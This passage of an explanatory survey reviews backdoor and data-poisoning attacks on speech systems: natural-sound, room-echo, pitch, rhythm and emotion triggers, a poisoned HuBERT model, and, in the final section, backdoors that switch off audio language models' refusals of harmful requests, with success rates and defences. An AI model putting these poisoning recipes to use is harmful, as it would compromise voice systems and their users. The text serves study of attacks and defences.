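When the trigger is a natural sound, nobody has to play it. Xin and colleagues recorded people talking while cicadas sang, used the recordings as poisoned examples and reported that the attack success rate remained high in real surroundings. They describe a trade-off in choosing the sound. Rain is common, so it activates the backdoor often, but this gives the owner more chances to notice that the system fails in the rain. Thunder is rarer, so the backdoor stays hidden for longer but is activated less often.

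In *Opportunistic Backdoor Attacks*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2022) choose the ambient sound most likely to occur near the targeted system as the trigger. The attacker then does not need a loudspeaker, which someone might find. According to Lan and colleagues, however, the method requires a powerful attacker at the training stage, and the right sound may not occur for a long time. The attacker also cannot control when the backdoor activates, so the method would suit someone who wants unexplained malfunctions but be of little use for opening a particular door on a given night.

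### A phrase added to Whisper's transcript

These attacks all target models that choose from a short list of words or speakers. Whisper transcribes whole sentences, so an attacker can try to make it output a complete command. Bartolini and colleagues imagine a robotics laboratory that wants a vehicle to follow spoken instructions. The laboratory fine-tunes the smallest version of Whisper on a downloaded dataset of instructions, unaware that someone has poisoned the dataset. The triggers are sounds that fit the setting: a finger snap, a car horn, a forklift's reversing alarm and a hydraulic lift.

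In a poisoned example, the sound comes just before or after the speech, and the transcript contains an extra phrase. Suppose a horn sounds just after a worker asks the vehicle to fetch a ball. The backdoored model transcribes the request and adds a phrase such as "move forward and stop". Software that reads only the transcript cannot distinguish the added phrase from the worker's words.

The researchers tested five triggers, including two-beep and three-beep versions of the forklift alarm, with five phrases and poisoning rates from 0.5% to 5%. They repeated each combination five times. The training set had about 1,700 recordings, so even the highest rate meant altering only about 85. At that rate, all the triggers succeeded about 90% of the time when joined to speech. Longer phrases were not clearly harder to plant than short ones. The word error rate on clean speech changed by less than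 half a percentage point and sometimes improved.

The hydraulic lift was the exception, barely reaching 60% when played by itself. Bartolini and colleagues suspect it sounded too much like the industrial noise they had mixed into the training recordings to make the dataset attractive. All the tests were digital, and the trigger never overlapped with the worker's words, which is the hardest timing case. One test did mix the trigger with unintelligible background talk.

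### Removing everything that is not speech

Voice activity detection software decides which parts of a recording contain speech. Many systems already use it to avoid processing silence and noise. Bartolini and colleagues tried it as a defence because none of these triggers is speech. They used a free detector called Silero VAD, which cuts the recording into chunks lasting a few hundredths of a second and scores how likely each one is to contain a voice. The defence discards the low-scoring chunks, joins the rest and passes the result to Whisper.

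Filtering the audio with Silero, a voice activity detector, almost eliminated the attack when the trigger was a finger snap or a hydraulic lift. It worked least well on a car horn immediately after speech, where the attack success rate fell only from about 90% to about 60%. Silero takes earlier chunks of audio into account when it scores a new one, so a long sentence may raise the score of a horn that follows it. Stricter filtering removed more triggers but also more speech. The settings the researchers recommend raised the word error rate from 1% to 4%, and the strictest raised it to 9.5%. The extra errors could themselves be a safety problem in a vehicle that follows spoken orders.

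The type of trigger can also cause a detector to fail. In *Evil Operation* (2023), Ye, Yan and colleagues use added silence as the trigger and report that two voice activity detectors, including Silero, did not stop the attack. Bartolini and colleagues think the detectors may have been running on default settings, and found in their own tests that the settings make a large difference.

Voice activity detection has a more basic limit when a trigger overlaps with speech. If a siren sounds while someone is talking, the same chunk contains both, so the filter has to either keep the siren or delete the words. The filter therefore protects best against triggers that fall in a pause, but position-independent triggers often overlap with speech.

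### Altering a shared model before others adapt it

Yun and colleagues plant a backdoor in a general-purpose speech model before other developers adapt it. They tested this attack, Foundation Acoustic model Backdoor (FAB), on HuBERT and WavLM, with a siren, a dog bark, a flute and an oboe as triggers. Most of their tests used HuBERT and the siren.

A general-purpose speech model does not transcribe anything by itself. It converts each moment of a recording into a representation, a long list of numbers from which a smaller model can work out the words, the speaker or the mood. FAB tampers with these numbers. Its training minimizes the sum of two losses:

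loss = κ · D(ô, v) + L(clean)

Here ô is the representation of a recording that contains the trigger, and v is a fixed list of numbers, all ones in most experiments. D is the cosine distance, which is zero when two lists point in the same direction, and κ sets the balance between the two parts. Minimizing D pushes every triggered recording towards the same representation, whoever is speaking and whatever they say. A developer's model that receives v can't recognize the words or the voice, because v contains no information about either.

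The second part, L(clean), keeps the model useful when there is no trigger. It copies the way HuBERT was originally trained. Software sorts short frames of speech into clusters of similar sounds and hides some frames. The model learns to predict each hidden frame's cluster from the surrounding speech. Publishers often keep the original clusters private, so Yun and colleagues recreated them by running other speech through the clean model and clustering its outputs. This worked nearly as well as using the originals.

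The attack needed about 115 hours of unlabelled speech, roughly 8% as many recordings as HuBERT's original training set. With a quarter of that speech, it mostly failed, with a word error rate of 25.4% on triggered recordings. A simpler method, adapted from an attack on text models, tries to keep the model's representations of clean speech close to the original model's. It reached a word error rate of only 59.4% on triggered recordings and did more damage than the main attack on recordings without the trigger.

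Many developers' systems use all the layers of the speech model, so an attack on the last layer alone leaves useful information in the earlier ones. When Yun and colleagues attacked only the last layer, a speaker-identification system still named the right person 74.3% of the time with the siren playing. Forcing the fixed representation at an intermediate layer worked better, because all the later layers then receive the damaged version.

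### Nine tasks and a siren

The researchers built systems for nine tasks on the original and backdoored versions of HuBERT, then tested them with and without a siren at a tenth of the speech's power. In the table, diarization means working out who spoke when, and BLEU measures how closely a translation matches a reference. Higher BLEU scores are better.

| Task and measure | Original, no siren | Original, siren | Backdoored, no siren | Backdoored, siren |
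|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcription, word error rate | 11.4% | 14.4% | 11.4% | 98.4% |
| Phoneme recognition, error rate | 5.6% | 8.2% | 5.4% | 99.8% |
| Keyword spotting, accuracy | 95.7% | 93.3% | 94.3% | 28.0% |
| Intent classification, accuracy | 98.1% | 95.5% | 98.2% | 6.6% |
| English–German translation, BLEU | 15.9 | 14.2 | 15.9 | 0.9 |
| Emotion recognition, accuracy | 62.0% | 61.2% | 61.3% | 34.7% |
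| Speaker identification, accuracy | 81.9% | 79.1% | 76.9% | 0.7% |
| Speaker verification, equal error rate | 5.8% | 6.1% | 5.5% | 31.3% |
| Speaker diarization, error rate | 6.3% | 6.8% | 6.6% | 25.3% |

The siren barely affects the original model, so the backdoor, not the noise, causes the damage. When the siren plays, the backdoored model fails almost completely at transcription, translation and speaker identification. It can still tell voices apart to some extent in speaker verification, where its equal error rate is below the 50% that guessing would give.

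Clean performance holds up well in eight of the nine tasks. In the ninth, speaker identification, it drops by five percentage points with the siren backdoor and nearly twelve with the dog-bark backdoor. A developer who compared the result with published figures for HuBERT might notice the drop but could easily blame their own training.

Yun and colleagues emphasize that the backdoor survives fine-tuning. This is a real test for transcription, where the developer's training changes the speech model's weights. For the other tasks, developers normally leave those weights unchanged and train only a small model on top, which would not be expected to remove the backdoor.

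An attacker using FAB can ruin a transcript but cannot make it contain a chosen sentence such as "unlock the door", as the attacker in Bartolini and colleagues' scenario can. Nor can FAB make a speaker-identification system name a chosen person. The speaker-verification result does not show that an impostor would get in, because the equal error rate combines false acceptances and false rejections. A real voice lock has a fixed threshold, so the siren might mainly shut out the rightful user. The plausible harms are those of sabotage, such as a voice-controlled machine that stops following commands or a call recording with no usable transcript.

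### Two loudspeakers in a room

For the over-the-air test, Yun and colleagues played 204 speech recordings through a tablet one metre from a laptop's microphone. In the most realistic version, a second loudspeaker on the opposite side of the microphone played a one-second siren during the speech. The backdoored model's word error rate was 82.7%, compared with 24.8% for the original model under the same conditions. When a single loudspeaker played both the speech and the siren, the rates were almost the same, at 80.7% and 25.1%.

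Without the siren, the original model's word error rate in the room was 15.3%. The siren by itself therefore added about ten percentage points, and the backdoor accounts for most of the rest. One second of sound can ruin the transcription of a much longer recording because HuBERT is a transformer, a network that represents each moment using information from all the others. The researchers did nothing special during training to account for room acoustics. The backdoor still worked, perhaps because a loud, distinctive siren stays recognizable under more distortion than a faint pattern does. The test used recorded speech, which makes it somewhat easier than the one with live speakers in *FlowMur*.

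Everyone present would have heard the trigger. The researchers matched the siren's perceived loudness to that of the speech, and the total level at the microphone was about 80 decibels. They describe the trigger as inconspicuous, but their evidence is that the original model still works while the siren is playing, which measures the sound's effect on software rather than on people. Whether people would find it suspicious depends on the place. They would ignore a siren outside a city office, for example, but notice an oboe beside a cash machine.

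Quieter triggers also work, but less well against speaker verification. When the siren had a hundredth of the speech's power in both training and testing, the word error rate was still 93.4% in digital tests. The equal error rate for speaker verification was only 15.5%, about half its value with the louder siren.

### A beep, then a bark

An everyday sound can activate a backdoor by accident, and people will soon notice a transcription system that fails whenever an ambulance passes. Yun and colleagues do not report whether sirens other than the one they recorded activate the backdoor. They also built a version whose trigger is a beep followed by a dog bark, which should be much harder to set off by chance.

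The order of the sounds mattered. The backdoored model's word error rate was 81.9% for a beep followed by a bark, but 12.5% for a bark followed by a beep. It was 11.9% for a beep alone and 14.9% for a bark alone, close to the 11.4% for clean speech. The original model's error rate on the full sequence was 14.2%.

This makes the backdoor harder to find as well as harder to set off. A cautious developer could test a downloaded model by playing common sounds over speech, and might well try a siren or a barking dog. But testing every ordered pair from a library of 100 sounds would mean trying 9,900 combinations, and an attacker could use more than two sounds.

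### Pruning, deleting and retraining

Fine-pruning assumes that a backdoor uses units in the network that clean speech leaves mostly idle. Lan and colleagues found that pruning disabled the whistle backdoor before it hurt clean accuracy, but with their optimized trigger, clean accuracy fell first. FAB resists pruning in a similar way. Pruning 40% of the model raised the word error rate on clean speech from 11.4% to 17.9%, while the rate with the siren was still 85.6%. Pruning 60% lowered the rate with the siren to 37.3% but raised the clean rate to 23.4%, about double its original value.

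Deleting some of the input frames to try to break up the trigger was worse than doing nothing. With 40% of the frames deleted, the word error rate was 83.2% on clean speech and 99.7% on speech with the siren.

Long fine-tuning largely removes the backdoor's effect. In the standard setup, a developer adapts the speech model to transcription with 10 hours of labelled speech. Yun and colleagues trained for about 12.8 times as long, with up to 100 hours of speech. With 80 hours or more, the word error rate on triggered speech fell below 20%, not far from the 14.4% that the siren causes in a model without a backdoor. Doubling the amount of speech used to plant the backdoor restored some of its effect when developers fine-tuned with up to 60 hours, but not when they used more.

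This defence helps even if the developer does not suspect that there is a trigger. But it requires that much labelled speech, which general-purpose models are supposed to make unnecessary and a small team working in a less common language may not have. Yun and colleagues tested the defence only on transcription, the one task of the nine for which they say enough labelled data exists. For the other eight, a developer's best protection is probably to download the model from its original publisher, since the attack depends on someone choosing the altered copy.

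## The echo of a room as the trigger

An attacker who plays a sound near a microphone cannot control how the room distorts it. Chen and colleagues say this distortion is why digital triggers fail in real rooms. Their attack, TrojanRoom, uses the distortion as the trigger, so the attacker needs no loudspeaker and only has to speak in the right room.

### What a room does to a sound

When someone makes a single, extremely short click in a room, a microphone picks up the click itself, then separate reflections from the nearest surfaces, then a dense tail of weaker reflections that dies away. This pattern, called the room impulse response, gives the delay and strength of every copy of the click. It depends on the room and on the positions of the source and the microphone.

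Each number, or sample, in a digital recording acts like a small click with its own echoes, and the microphone records the sum of all the clicks and echoes. This operation, called convolution, is the ∗ in the formula for the received sound, h ∗ x + n, where h is the room impulse response, x is the speech with any added trigger, and n is the noise. For example, speech of just three samples, 3, 1 and 2, might play in a room with a full-strength direct path and one echo that arrives two samples later at half strength. The room's impulse response is then (1, 0, 0.5).

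| Sample | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct sound | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Echo | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Sum, without noise | 3 | 1 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The third value has risen from 2 to 3.5, and the sound continues after the speech has stopped. A real recording contains thousands of reflections. At 16 kHz, a reflection that travels 3.4 metres further than the direct sound arrives 160 samples later. The formula also assumes that the room stays the same while the sound crosses it. *Real-time, Universal, and Robust Adversarial Attacks Against Speaker Recognition Systems* (2020) describes this as the usual assumption.

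### Do echoes break other triggers?

Chen and colleagues reproduced four earlier triggers and tested them over the air. The attack success rate fell clearly for a 1 kHz tone and a 21 kHz tone, although the 8 kHz limit of most speech systems would block the higher tone even without echoes. A sound optimized during training worked between 35% and 98% of the time depending on the model, below the 99% that Shi and colleagues reported for this method. A burst of background noise remained effective over the air but made two of the models less accurate on normal speech.

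Other experiments suggest that rooms usually weaken triggers without disabling them. The siren that Yun and colleagues played still ruined most of a transcript. In *GDBack*, the trigger is a filter that delays some frequencies slightly more than others. Simulated echoes lasting 0.8 seconds lowered its success rate from 99.7% to 82.0%, while the model's accuracy at recognizing speakers fell from 98.9% to 40.2%. In a real room, with the microphone one metre away, the trigger worked 78% to 99% of the time on three models. In tests by Krčo and colleagues, moderate echo lowered the success rate of a natural voice trigger from 90.2% to 83.5%. The diagnosis is therefore right for some triggers but too strong as a general rule.

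### The room as the trigger

Chen and colleagues first measured the impulse response of a meeting room by playing a rising tone through a loudspeaker 1.5 metres from a microphone. They convolved 10% of the training speech with this response and changed the labels of those samples to the target label. After training, they played ordinary recordings from the same spot. The room's echo added the trigger, and the attack succeeded about 98% of the time against both a command recognizer and a speaker recognizer.

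*Imperceptible Rhythm Backdoor Attacks* (2024) describes an earlier attack that used reverberation as a trigger, alongside other music effects. In those digital tests, software added the reverberation to the file, whereas in the meeting room it came from the room itself.

The test had a weakness because the researchers recorded the clean comparison speech from only 20 centimetres away, where echoes are faint. The models might have learned only to distinguish echoing speech from speech with little echo, in which case the backdoor would activate in almost any room. A usable attack also had to work without test tones, which would attract attention in someone else's room.

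### Estimating the echo from a description

The attacker instead notes the room's dimensions, its surface materials and the position of the device, then picks a place to stand. Published tables list how much sound common materials absorb. From these, a standard formula estimates the reverberation time, which is how long a sound takes to fall to a millionth of its original energy:

reverberation time = 24 ln(10) · V / ( −c · S · ln(1 − α) )

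V is the room's volume, S its total surface area, c the speed of sound and α the average share of sound that the surfaces absorb. For a room of 6 by 5 by 3 metres whose surfaces absorb 10%, the formula gives about 1.1 seconds. If carpets and curtains raise the share to 20%, the time falls to about 0.5 seconds.

Chen and colleagues trained a generative network on about 58,000 impulse responses. The network produces artificial echoes to match ten numbers: the room's three dimensions, the coordinates of the attacker and the device, and the reverberation time. A random input makes each echo slightly different, so the victim's model learns the general character of the room rather than one exact pattern. Poisoning with echoes from random rooms worked poorly, which suggests that matching the room is necessary.

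The estimated reverberation times were within 0.06 seconds of the measured ones in all five test rooms. Other attackers' estimates may be less accurate. The absorption figures published for the rooms apply only at 1 kHz, and putting them into the formula gives about 0.8 seconds for the third room. Chen and colleagues report an estimate of 1.23 seconds for that room and a measurement of 1.29, so they presumably had more detailed data.

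### Hiding the poison and sparing other users

Developers often convolve clean training speech with impulse responses from many rooms so that their models can handle echoes, which makes an echo in a training file look normal. *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack* (2018) describes the practice and applies the same idea to adversarial sounds that must still work when played in a room. Chen and colleagues gave the poisoned files artificial echoes of the target room and gave the other files real echoes from elsewhere. The real echoes help hide the poisoned files and also teach the model to respond normally to echoing speech from other rooms.

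The poisoned clips are still mislabeled, which could expose them. It is also unclear how well the method would work for an outsider. Chen and colleagues assume an attacker who can only poison data, but developers normally add echoes after collecting the recordings. Someone who contributes clips that already have the target room's echo cannot ensure that the developer will add other echoes to the clean clips and none to the poisoned ones. An employee who handles the training data could ensure both.

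Everyone who speaks in the room produces the echo, so if the echo alone activated the backdoor, the owner would soon notice. The attackers therefore poison only one source class, such as a word outside the command list or a person who is not an enrolled user. If the source word is "marble" and the target is "unlock", the backdoor should activate when someone says "marble" in the target room, but not when someone says "lights" there or "marble" somewhere else. In speaker recognition, the source class is the attacker's voice and the target is an enrolled user.

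### Six systems in five rooms

The five rooms ranged from about 3.5 by 3.2 metres to 9.4 by 7.2 metres, with reverberation times between 0.56 and 1.97 seconds. The researchers again played recorded speech through a loudspeaker. These are the averages over the rooms for systems that recognize 10 commands or 100 speakers:

| System | Task | Clean accuracy, original model | Clean accuracy, backdoored model | Attack success rate |
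|---|---|---|---|---|
| DS-CNN | Commands | 83.6% | 81.5% | 93.2% |
| Att-RNN | Commands | 91.5% | 88.9% | 94.5% |
| BC-ResNet | Commands | 93.0% | 90.5% | 92.9% |
| X-Vector | Speakers | 93.0% | 94.5% | 97.4% |
| DeepSpeaker | Speakers | 97.3% | 96.6% | 100% |
| Ecapa-TDNN | Speakers | 91.9% | 90.9% | 100% |

On larger versions of the tasks, the attack had a success rate of at least 93.5% with 35 commands and 100% with 250 speakers. The poisoning rate was 10%. In tests that varied this rate, the attack needed at least 6% to work well on one command recognizer and at least 5% on the speaker recognizer.

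Chen and colleagues tested the attack with the loudspeaker in 41 places in one room, some more than 5 metres from the microphone, and the success rate stayed high in most of them. The lowest rates, 63.4% for command recognition and 86.1% for speaker recognition, came from places close to the microphone, where the direct sound drowns out the echoes.

Results were less consistent when five volunteers spoke in person from 1.5 metres away, with average success rates ranging from 43.4% to 95.1% for commands and from 85.7% to 100% for speaker recognition. The headline figure of over 92% for commands therefore applies to recordings played through a loudspeaker, although the attack in this scenario is meant to work without them.

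None of the volunteers' voices were in the training data. Chen and colleagues consider this a strength of the attack, since it works for people the model has never heard. But the result also undermines the claim that the backdoor responds only to the source class. The speaker-recognition backdoor seems to react to any unfamiliar voice, so an innocent visitor might activate it by talking. Enrolled users are probably safer, because clean accuracy held up. However, that figure combines speech with and without the room's echo, so it does not show how often the system misidentifies an enrolled user who stands where the attacker stood.

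### Who would notice

A person in the room would hear only someone talking. To test whether someone checking the training files would notice the echo, Chen and colleagues asked 30 volunteers to pick out poisoned clips after hearing examples. The volunteers flagged 21.7% of the clips with the echo, compared with 49.5% to 86.7% for the four older triggers.

The study does not report how many clean clips they flagged, so some of the 21.7% may be false alarms. In the listening test by Lan and colleagues, volunteers did not rate a similar share of untouched clips as clean. They also flagged nearly half the clips with the inaudible 21 kHz tone. They may have been guessing or may have heard a click like the one Koffas and colleagues noticed.

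Chen and colleagues also tested two liveness detectors, programs that try to distinguish a live speaker from a loudspeaker. On a standard set of replayed recordings, the detectors had equal error rates of 19.2% and 12.7%. When they had to separate the volunteers' triggered speech from their normal speech, the rates rose to 42.3% and 39.4%, not far from guessing, as expected given that both kinds of speech were live. Liveness detection can stop an attacker who plays a recording, but it offers little protection when the attacker speaks live.

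### When the room changes

The attack assumes that the attacker can learn the room's layout in advance, enter the room to speak, and find the furniture roughly where it was. Adding or removing chairs made little difference to the attack's success, and two to ten people walking around reduced it only slightly. Moving the desks and chairs or rearranging the whole room greatly reduced it.

The small effect of people is surprising, because a person's body measurably alters a room's echoes. *SoundCam* (Wang, Clarke and colleagues, 2023) used impulse responses to detect people and track their positions. *Sensitivity of Room Impulse Responses in Changing Acoustic Environment* (2025) found in the SoundCam data that the altered reflections reveal where the person is standing. The backdoor probably relies on broader properties, such as how quickly the echoes fade, which would also explain why it works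 from so many places in the same room.

This tolerance makes the trigger less specific to one room. Chen and colleagues digitally tested models backdoored for one room on speech convolved with the echo of another. In rooms of similar size and materials, the attack succeeded 37% to 69% of the time for command recognition and 42% to 92% for speaker recognition. Even in dissimilar rooms, the rate sometimes reached about 42%. An attacker might therefore use a model of one hotel room to attack others of the same design, but speech from the source class could also activate the backdoor in rooms the attacker didn't intend to target.

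### Attempts to remove the echo or the backdoor

Ordinary audio filters did little to stop the attack. When Chen and colleagues kept only the frequencies between 0.5 and 3 kHz, it still succeeded more than 75% of the time for commands and 99% for speakers. Lower sampling rates and coarser rounding weakened the attack but also reduced clean accuracy. Echo affects the whole recording, so a filter cannot remove it the way it can remove a high-pitched tone.

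Echo cancellation is a more direct defence, but the version tested needs a copy of the speech without the room's echo, which a real device never has. With that copy, it sharply weakened the attack, but it also worsened recognition for normal users who spoke from a distance.

Defences that examine the model or its training data fared no better:

- **Fine-pruning** left the backdoor working until the researchers had removed every unit in the layer they pruned.
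- **Spectral signatures**, a method that discards training clips whose internal representations stand out, caught 1.2% of the poisoned command clips and 18.9% of the poisoned speaker clips.
- **Neural Cleanse** searches for a small added pattern that can push inputs into one class. It gave the backdoored command model a suspicion score of 1.94, just below the threshold of 2. The search could not reconstruct an echo, so the researchers had it look for added noise instead.

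Defenders can also exploit the trigger's dependence on the room. *STEP* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study from an overlapping team, alters the acoustics of a recording, for example by adding another room's echo, and checks whether the model's answer changes. This detector separated recordings with the room trigger from clean ones with an equal error rate of 7.5%. It can block a suspicious recording but does not remove the backdoor. Rearranging the furniture also makes the attack less likely to work, even if the owner does not know the model has a backdoor, though an attacker who learns the new layout could look for another place to stand.

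## Pitch, rhythm, emotion and speed as triggers

A room's echo alters the whole recording, and an attacker can do the same in any room by changing the pitch, speed, voice or emotion of the speech.

Koffas, Pajola and colleagues (2022), in *Going In Style*, use two formulas to separate this from adding a sound. Adding a sound gives

F(x) = x + ε

where x is the clean speech and ε is the trigger, which is the same in every poisoned clip. Transforming the speech gives

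F(x) = S(x)

where S is an operation such as raising the pitch. In their terms, the trigger is then something the recording "is" rather than something it "has".

Subtracting ε from a clip with an added sound leaves the clean speech. A defender who does not know ε can look for a sound that recurs across clips, or cut out the frequencies or moments that contain it. A transformation S adds no recurring sound to find or remove, because the change it makes, S(x) − x, differs from clip to clip. For example, raising a voice by n semitones (the steps between neighbouring piano keys) multiplies its frequencies by 2^(n/12). Ten semitones multiply them by about 1.78, which moves a 120 Hz voice to 214 Hz and a 200 Hz voice to 356 Hz. The trigger has no frequency band of its own, and many people naturally speak at a pitch of around 214 Hz.

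That overlap is also a problem for the attacker. If the altered speech falls within the normal range, the model has trouble learning to respond to it differently, and some people will activate the backdoor just by talking. Koffas and colleagues chose transformations that were unlikely to occur in the training data, which makes a backdoor easier to plant but also makes the altered speech more noticeable to a listener.

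### Guitar effects

They applied six combinations of guitar effects to clips from the thirty-word version of Speech Commands, and trained the same three network designs as in the experiments with the 21 kHz tone. With at most 1% of the clips poisoned, the best combination activated the backdoor 96% of the time. A few combinations exceeded 50% with only 0.1% poisoned. When they altered only clips of the target word and left the labels correct, just two of the six worked.

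Thirty people listened to a sample of the clips and said which word they heard. They recognized 95% of the untouched clips and 89% of those with a chorus effect, which mixes in a slightly delayed copy of the sound. They recognized only 45% of the clips with pitch shift, distortion and chorus together, one of the two combinations that worked without false labels. The test measured only whether people understood the clips, so even the words they recognized may have sounded odd.

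Networks without a backdoor also misrecognized about 70% of clips altered with either of the two most damaging combinations of effects, so an attacker who only wants to cause errors could use the effects alone. The backdoor lets the attacker choose which wrong answer the model gives.

### Pitch and timbre

*Towards Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against Speech Recognition via Elements of Sound* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) presents two triggers designed to sound more natural. One is a change of timbre, the quality that distinguishes two voices at the same pitch and loudness. Voice-conversion software re-creates each poisoned clip in another person's voice. The other trigger raises the pitch by five semitones and adds a short, high tone at the loudest point of the clip, where the speech masks it.

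With 1% of the training clips poisoned, the attack success rate was 90% to 97% for pitch triggers and 92% to 99.6% for timbre triggers across four networks and the ten-word and thirty-word versions of Speech Commands. Clean accuracy fell by less than one percentage point.

The pitch trigger combines raised pitch with an added tone. Cai and colleagues trained a network with both parts, then tested it on speech with raised pitch but no tone, which simulates a filter that removes the tone perfectly. The success rate fell from 95.8% to 65.0% for ten words and from 96.6% to 70.6% for thirty, so raised pitch alone still activated the backdoor in about two thirds of the clips.

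Smaller changes were much harder for the networks to learn. When the researchers trained with raised pitch alone, the attack succeeded 5% to 38% of the time at one semitone, depending on the network, and 82% to 89% of the time at seven. Seven semitones is a large change, and the researchers warn that raising the pitch too far distorts the voice.

Removing the backdoor was also difficult. After further training on clean data a tenth the size of the original training set, both triggers still worked more than 45% of the time. Pruning reduced the attack success rate and clean accuracy by almost the same amount, presumably because the network handles a change of voice with units it also uses for normal speech.

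### Rhythm

*Imperceptible Rhythm Backdoor Attacks* presents a trigger that changes only the pace of the speech. Software repeats spectrogram frames to stretch the speech, or merges neighbouring frames to squeeze it. A vocoder, a network that turns spectrograms into sound, then rebuilds the clip, and the attackers add silence to keep its total length the same.

Poisoning 150 to 200 clips, less than 1% of the training set, gave a success rate above 99.9% on four word-recognition networks trained on the first version of Speech Commands. The trigger also worked at least 97% of the time on models that recognize a speaker's emotion.

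The paper describes the change in rhythm as slight, but its main results come from speech stretched to twice its length or squeezed to half. A 20% stretch worked only 11% of the time with 50 poisoned clips and 87% with 200. The researchers measured stealth with software that scores speech quality, transcribes words and compares voices. They did not test human listeners, who would probably notice double-speed speech sooner than a voice-comparison program would.

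### Emotion

An attacker who uses emotion as the trigger may not need to edit any audio. In *EmoBack*, Schoof, Conti and colleagues (2024) used datasets of actors reading sentences in different moods, with each clip already labelled by emotion. They picked one emotion and changed the speaker label on clips expressing it to a single target speaker. Speaker-identification models trained on these clips were meant to identify anyone who sounds sad, for example, as that speaker.

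The researchers poisoned 5% or 10% of the clips and trained three speaker-identification networks. At 10%, the attack's highest success rates on English recordings were around 95%, for sad and neutral speech. On Chinese recordings, the success rate reached 98.9%. The attack was less effective against the simplest network, at 52% to 89% across the two languages, and on a much smaller dataset of 1,440 clips.

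The 98.9% figure is less alarming than it looks because it comes from neutral speech. People speak neutrally most of the time, so a system with this backdoor would misidentify almost everyone in everyday use, and its owner would quickly notice. Sadness is a more plausible trigger because it is less common.

The way the researchers set the poisoning rate also made the backdoor easier to learn. They deleted clips with the chosen emotion, such as sadness, until its share of the dataset matched the intended rate. This seems to mean that every remaining sad clip had the false label. An attacker who only contributes recordings to a public dataset could not delete the other sad clips. If so, the reported clean accuracy of at least 86.4% comes only from speech with other emotions, and does not show how the system handles an ordinary user who sounds sad.

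Schoof and colleagues tried coarser rounding, median filtering and resampling as defences, but none of them reduced the attack much without hurting normal recognition. Light pruning across many layers did better. In the best cases, with surprise as the trigger, it cut the attack success rate by about 40% and left clean accuracy almost intact. They did not retrain the pruned networks on clean data, which is the second step of fine-pruning and might have helped further.

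### Would someone who knows the speaker notice?

Cai and colleagues asked ten people whether clips sounded natural, using five clips for each attack. The listeners accepted 98% of the clips with raised pitch and all the clips with a converted voice, but rejected every clip with guitar effects. The clips were short recordings of strangers saying single words, and a natural-sounding clip in the wrong person's voice would pass this test.

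The software comparison in *Imperceptible Rhythm Backdoor Attacks* is a more relevant test because it checks each altered clip against the original speaker's voice. The software matched 99.2% of untouched clips. The results for altered clips are below, along with human listeners' judgments and the results of playing the sound across a room.

| Trigger | What listeners judged | Clips that software matched to the original speaker | Over-the-air success |
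|---|---|---|---|
| Guitar effects | Which word they heard | Not tested | Digital test only |
| Raised pitch with a hidden tone | Whether the clip sounded natural | 93.6% | 53% |
| Another person's timbre | Whether the clip sounded natural | 0.9% | 80% |
| Changed rhythm | No listeners | 97.6% to 98.7% | Digital test only |
| Acted emotion | No listeners | Not tested | Digital test only |

A changed timbre is therefore the least likely to fool a friend or colleague, even though the strangers in the listening test found it flawless. Software can still recognize the speaker when pitch is raised or rhythm is altered, but a friend might notice the change because they know how that person usually talks. A change in emotion is probably the easiest to explain away, since people sometimes sound sad. None of these experiments tested listeners who knew the speaker. Familiarity with the speaker matters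 most in a live conversation, because someone who checks a large public dataset will rarely know any of the voices.

An attacker must be the one talking, or must control the recording, to use these triggers, whereas a bystander can play a siren or a whistle while someone else talks. Sounding sad, changing speed and raising the pitch somewhat take only some acting. Producing another person's timbre requires software and a loudspeaker, unless the attacker recruits that person and uses their natural voice as the trigger.

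In their over-the-air tests, Cai and colleagues played finished recordings through computer speakers to a phone half a metre away, so the tests do not cover live acting. They attribute the weaker result for pitch to the phone, which may not have captured the high tone well. That explanation would fit their digital test, in which raised pitch without the tone worked 65% of the time.

### Models that listen and answer in words

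The systems described so far output a word, a speaker or an emotion from a fixed list. Audio language models take a recording and a written instruction, such as a request to describe the speaker, and write an answer in ordinary language. Some can also reply in speech.

Fortier, Thebaud and colleagues (2025), in *Where Do Backdoors Live?*, study a typical design with three components. The encoder is a speech model, such as HuBERT or Whisper's encoder, that turns the recording into a sequence of embeddings. The connector, a much smaller network, converts these into the form in which the language model represents words. The language model then reads the converted audio and the instruction as one sequence and writes the answer:

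answer = L( [ C(E(x)), T(p) ] )

Here x is the recording, p is the written instruction, and E, C and L are the encoder, connector and language model. T turns the instruction into embeddings, and the square brackets join the two sequences end to end. Developers usually take the encoder and the language model from other projects and train the connector themselves, and any of these parts could contain a backdoor.

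### Speaking quickly to get a harmful answer

Companies train language models to refuse dangerous requests. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in the Noise*, planted backdoors that turn off this refusal. A backdoored model declines a spoken request for help with fraud, but answers if the request contains the trigger.

They built AudioSafe, a benchmark of 2,000 items in nine risk categories, including malware, physical harm and invasion of privacy. For each attack, they put the trigger into 5% of the AudioSafe training data and changed the desired response from a refusal to a harmful answer. They also mixed in 1,000 examples of ordinary helpful conversation to keep the models useful. Clean accuracy here means the share of harmful requests without a trigger that the model refuses, which is an unusual use of the term. The attack success rate is the share of triggered requests that it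 answers.

The team compared five properties of sound on three openly available models. The last column gives the average success rate after filtering with Silero, the voice activity detector that Bartolini and colleagues tested on Whisper.

| Trigger | Qwen2-Audio | Qwen2.5-Omni | MiniCPM-o | Average after Silero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 100% | 100% | 100% | 83.3% |
| Emotion | 100% | 100% | 100% | 76.3% |
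| Background noise | 82.0% | 98.0% | 86.0% | 1.3% |
| Accent | 34.3% | 40.7% | 78.2% | 41.7% |
| Volume | 6.2% | 5.2% | 3.4% | 4.5% |

Silero almost eliminated the noise trigger, because noise is a separate sound that software can remove. Speed and emotion are properties of the speech that the filter is designed to keep, but Silero still weakened both on Qwen2-Audio, to 55% for speed and 35% for emotion. This is possibly because cutting out pauses changes the pace of an utterance, and people also use pauses to express mood.

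Lin and colleagues group the emotion trigger with the noise trigger, as a faint signal added to the recording. The Silero results do not fit that description well. On the other two models, the emotion trigger still worked at least 96% of the time after filtering, while the noise trigger worked at most 1% of the time. If the emotion trigger was an added sound, it must have closely resembled a voice.

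The paper's introduction reports success rates above 95% for emotion and speed triggers with as little as 3% poisoning. The detailed results are more modest, since at 3% the emotion trigger exceeded 90% and the speed trigger's success varied by model. Both triggers reached 100% in the main experiment, which used 5% poisoning.

### Why speed works and volume does not

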